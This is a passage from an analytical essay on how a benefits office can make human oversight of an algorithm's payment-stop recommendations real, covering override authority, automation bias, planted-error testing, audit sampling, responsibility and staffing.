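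Written permission to refuse a recommendation isn't enough if reviewers lack the time, guidance or management support to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives an example from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The Supervisor adds that reviewers may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of rejecting it if it later proves right.

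A low refusal rate doesn't show whether an office has this problem. Outside auditors found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. This may be because the tool is good or because the officers rarely question it. The benefits office would learn more by checking whether each refusal changed the outcome, and by asking caseworkers in confidence whether they believe they are allowed to refuse.

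The Supervisor suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output. Requiring an explanation only for rejections would make rejecting harder, and Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers rejected fewer suggestions when doing so meant extra work. The office could instead ask for the same short note either way, naming the decisive document. At 30 seconds each, notes for 100 cases would take 50 minutes. Beck and colleagues didn't test equal work for accepting and rejecting, so the notes might make people think or might only slow them down.

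Caseworkers also need to find out what their refusals achieve. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. It changed the assistant only once during the study. The researchers then gave the tutors' screens a conversation filter, which made the task more stimulating, and a way to share examples, which gave the tutors a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted that they had any effect. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't make up for this. The benefits office could at least send each caseworker a weekly list of her refusals and what became of them.

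Real authority also lets people refuse for bad reasons. The Supervisor reports a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Can an office improve decisions by removing options?

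Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing one burning tile after another. An AI agent scored every possible choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a small random adjustment, players could select only tiles that met this condition:

score of the tile ≥ score of the best tile − ε

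If three tiles score 1, 0.93 and 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. If ε is 0, only the highest-scoring tile remains, and if it is 1, the player can choose any tile. Players using this system did about 30 per cent better than players without it and over 2 per cent better than the agent alone. They may have beaten the agent because they could sometimes see things it couldn't, which the researchers' model allows for.

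In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy rose only when the AI left people a single action. They felt less responsible in that case, but not when they had two options, so an office may be able to remove some bad options without making its staff feel less responsible.

But both approaches rely on the system to keep a good option available. Faas and colleagues themselves warn that if an AI left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the person responsible. The decision to stop or continue a payment has only two options, so if the system had removed "continue" in the kitchen fire case, the caseworker would have had nothing left to decide. Narrowing would better suit a question with many possible answers, such as which documents to request from a family.

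Straitouri and colleagues describe ε as controlling "the level of human agency". It controls how many options a person has, which is part of her authority, but having more options doesn't mean she uses more judgement. For example, one player might pick at random from ten tiles while another thinks hard about two.

### Understanding: judging before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who sees "stop" before she opens the file may look only for reasons to stop. The office could hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own decision. If the two differ, she would look again or ask a colleague. The Supervisor says that some radiologists already work in this order and that it can reduce automation bias, although it suits only tasks that aren't urgent.

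Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes them as deliberate friction that encourages people to engage more critically with an AI system's output. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs, one of which had people decide first, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

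In a less demanding version, the caseworker judges parts of a case rather than the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 46 of which an AI model had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. People who saw the model's top two answers did much better than unaided people where the model was right, but hardly any better where it was wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of the questions, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show this imbalance. The caseworker could similarly answer "Was the £2,400 a regular payment?" and "Does an exception apply?" before seeing the system's assumptions.

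The office could also replace the recommendation with evidence on both sides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" support, which is meant to help people weigh possible answers themselves. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more willing to give a positive answer on weak evidence. If something similar happened in the benefits office, a caseworker who should require an 80 per cent probability before stopping a benefit might begin to accept 70 per cent. The office could easily miss this change if it only counted her correct decisions.

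### Planted errors and missed errors

To measure understanding, an office has to know which recommendations are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. The office therefore needs to count how many wrong recommendations each caseworker catches and how many correct ones she rejects.

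Airports already collect such data. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then immediately shows the screener whether she found them. The Supervisor recommends it as a way to keep people alert when real errors are rare. A benefits office could plant invented households among the real ones, so no family would lose money because of the test.

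Even experts may do badly on such tests. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest.

These rates would cause trouble in an office with a good system. Suppose the system is wrong in two cases out of 100. A caseworker with the experts' rates would catch 0.9 of the two errors on average and object to 9.8 of the 98 correct recommendations. If all her objections were final, the office would make nearly 11 mistakes instead of two. More generally, final refusals reduce the number of mistakes only if

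e × h > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones she catches and f the share of correct ones she rejects. With the experts' rates, the system would have to be wrong in more than 18.5 per cent of cases before her refusals helped.

Caseworkers who apply written rules may raise fewer false alarms than people who rate teaching. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Still, the formula gives a good reason to let a refusal put the stop on hold and start an inquiry, rather than settle the case. The inquiry could simply be a call to ask the family where the £2,400 came from.

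Estimating a caseworker's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If the true rate is 44 per cent, an estimate from 20 planted cases could easily be off by 22 percentage points, and one from 100 cases by about 10. At one planted case a day, the office would need 20 working weeks to collect 100 for each caseworker. The tests also cover only errors that someone has thought of, so if nobody in the office had noticed that the system misreads insurance money, nobody would plant a case about it.

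Auditors therefore have to read real cases too, including those in which the caseworker agreed with the system. If they check only her refusals, they will find her false alarms but none of the errors she missed. In the example, she agrees with about 89 recommendations, of which about one is wrong. An auditor picking agreements at random would have to read 80 on average to find one error, or 20 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The Supervisor recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system is less confident, and representative samples so that auditors notice if one group fares worse. The paper also acknowledges that auditors usually find these errors after the harm is done, and that the check does not help with the cases of families outside the sample.

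An office may prefer a checklist because it is cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives sample items based on Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The caseworker who clicks without judging could pass all three. The paper contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. Experiments give better evidence, but they need specialists, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the system. Some goals, such as fairness, also have no agreed right answer to test against.

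Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an experiment, for example by starting with the checklist and running the experiment if the result isn't clear. For the benefits office, that seems too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. It would be better to use the checklist to find missing conditions, such as training, and planted errors to test whether the conditions are enough. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The office should therefore choose its pass mark before it sees the results.

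### Responsibility: names that match powers

Davidovic thinks that when the purpose is to assign responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment may do, as long as it is clear. This is plausible for a duty to explain a decision or pay compensation, because a family is better off if it knows whom to ask. It doesn't work for blame, because an arbitrary assignment doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Davidovic also requires that the responsible person know enough to form a justified belief. Otherwise that person could never justifiably use the system, and on some accounts their ignorance would excuse them from whatever it did.

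The office needs to name several responsible people rather than one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they watch many decisions and change the system or the way people work with it. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. The caseworker could answer for the files she has judged, her manager for the workload and the decision to use the system, and a compliance officer for checking that both do their part.

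The office could test the arrangement by asking what each named person could have changed in last month's decisions. Anyone who could have changed nothing shouldn't be named. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

People with the right powers may still not use them if they would lose their bonus or their manager's goodwill. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose reported income didn't match tax records. According to the Supervisor, staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. The benefits office should treat careful refusals and careful approvals the same way when they turn out to be wrong, and it shouldn't rank caseworkers by the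 number of cases they finish.

Trials of such protections are hard to find, but there is some evidence on rewards. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved results. Static incentives led people to put the reward ahead of doing the task well. An office that paid caseworkers a fixed bonus for each refusal could expect the same problem, because they would soon find reasons to refuse.

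The family also needs a way to demand an answer. The letter announcing the stop should state which money the office counted and under which rule, and give the number of someone who can open the file and restore the payments. The Supervisor recommends clear appeal procedures and telling people how their complaints have changed the system. The office can test its procedure by having someone call about an invented case and recording whether the person who answers can explain the stop and reverse it. If ten of the 50 families whose payments stop each day call for 15 minutes each, answering them takes two and a half hours of staff time a day.

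### One hundred cases in eight hours

If a full review takes 15 minutes, the caseworker can judge 32 cases in an eight-hour day. A hundred cases take 25 hours, or a day's work for just over three reviewers. If one person has to approve them all that day, 17 hours of necessary review won't get done.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the AI's weak points or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly.

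The table compares five arrangements for a day with 50 recommendations to stop payments and 50 to continue them. One recommendation of each kind is wrong.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | What happens to the wrong stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker approves all 100 | 1 | It probably takes effect under her name | She may take the blame for a check she had no time to make |
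| Caseworkers judge all 100 | 3.1 | Someone has a real chance to catch it | Three times the staff |
| Caseworkers judge the 50 stops; the system continues the other payments | 1.6 | Someone has a real chance to catch it | Most wrong continuations go unnoticed |
| One caseworker judges 32 cases chosen by a rule | 1 | It depends on the rule | At least 18 stops take effect unread, or wait |
| Nobody approves single cases; staff test the system, sample its decisions and hear appeals | 1 or more | It takes effect unless a test has already exposed the fault | Families lose money before anyone looks |

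The fourth arrangement depends on who writes the rule. If the system picks the cases where its confidence is lowest, it may leave out the kitchen fire family, because it could have very high confidence that £2,400 is above the limit. A better rule would also include the kinds of case in which families have won appeals, and some cases chosen at random. But even if the caseworker judged only stops, 18 would be left each day, and if they waited for her, 90 would build up by the end of a five-day week.

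The third arrangement seems the best of the five, because a family can lose its home after a wrong stop, while the office may be able to recover a wrong payment. With two caseworkers, each would judge 25 stops, and between them they would also read five continuations chosen at random and one planted case. Each would then have 28 cases, which would take seven hours and leave an hour to call families about doubtful stops. If ten families a day also phoned for an explanation, the office would need somebody else to take some of the calls.

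Nearly all the files in this caseworker's day are proposals to stop payments, so she knows what the system has recommended even if her screen hides it. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in many more files where the system recommended continuing payments, and it would soon need a third caseworker. Asking her about the parts of the case partly solves the problem. She may guess that the system recommended stopping the payments, but she doesn't know whether it relied on the £2,400, a change of address or something else, so she still has to find out what the file contains.

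A second reviewer could improve decisions in the hardest cases. The Supervisor describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle", in which either one person checks the other's decision or both decide without knowing the other's view. If each catches 44 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 31 per cent of errors. But two people who have seen the same recommendation may well make the same mistake. Full reviews by two people would also halve the number of cases the office can handle.

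Dropping individual approval altogether may be an improvement on the first arrangement. If the caseworker has no time to judge, about as many wrong stops take effect with her approval as without it. Without the approvals, she would have eight hours to read 20 sampled decisions and spend three hours on appeals and tests, and nobody could blame her for stops she never judged. The agency would have to answer for the policy instead. The Supervisor describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that would help to hold the agency to this. Organisations would have to justify their use of a system in a detailed report, change their auditors regularly, publish the results of tests on human oversight and face challenges in court. Green's plan for institutional oversight has a similar aim.

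That may be enough for continuations, but for stops it relies too much on families to appeal. One wrong stop a day adds up to 250 in a year of 250 working days. If one family in five appealed, the other 200 cases would come to light only through a test or a sample.

If the office can pay for only one caseworker, it could limit the system to proposing 32 stops a day, or fewer if she also has to answer the phone. All other payments would continue until she had time to review them. Some households would receive public money they aren't entitled to, but the office, rather than the families, would bear the cost of having too few staff.
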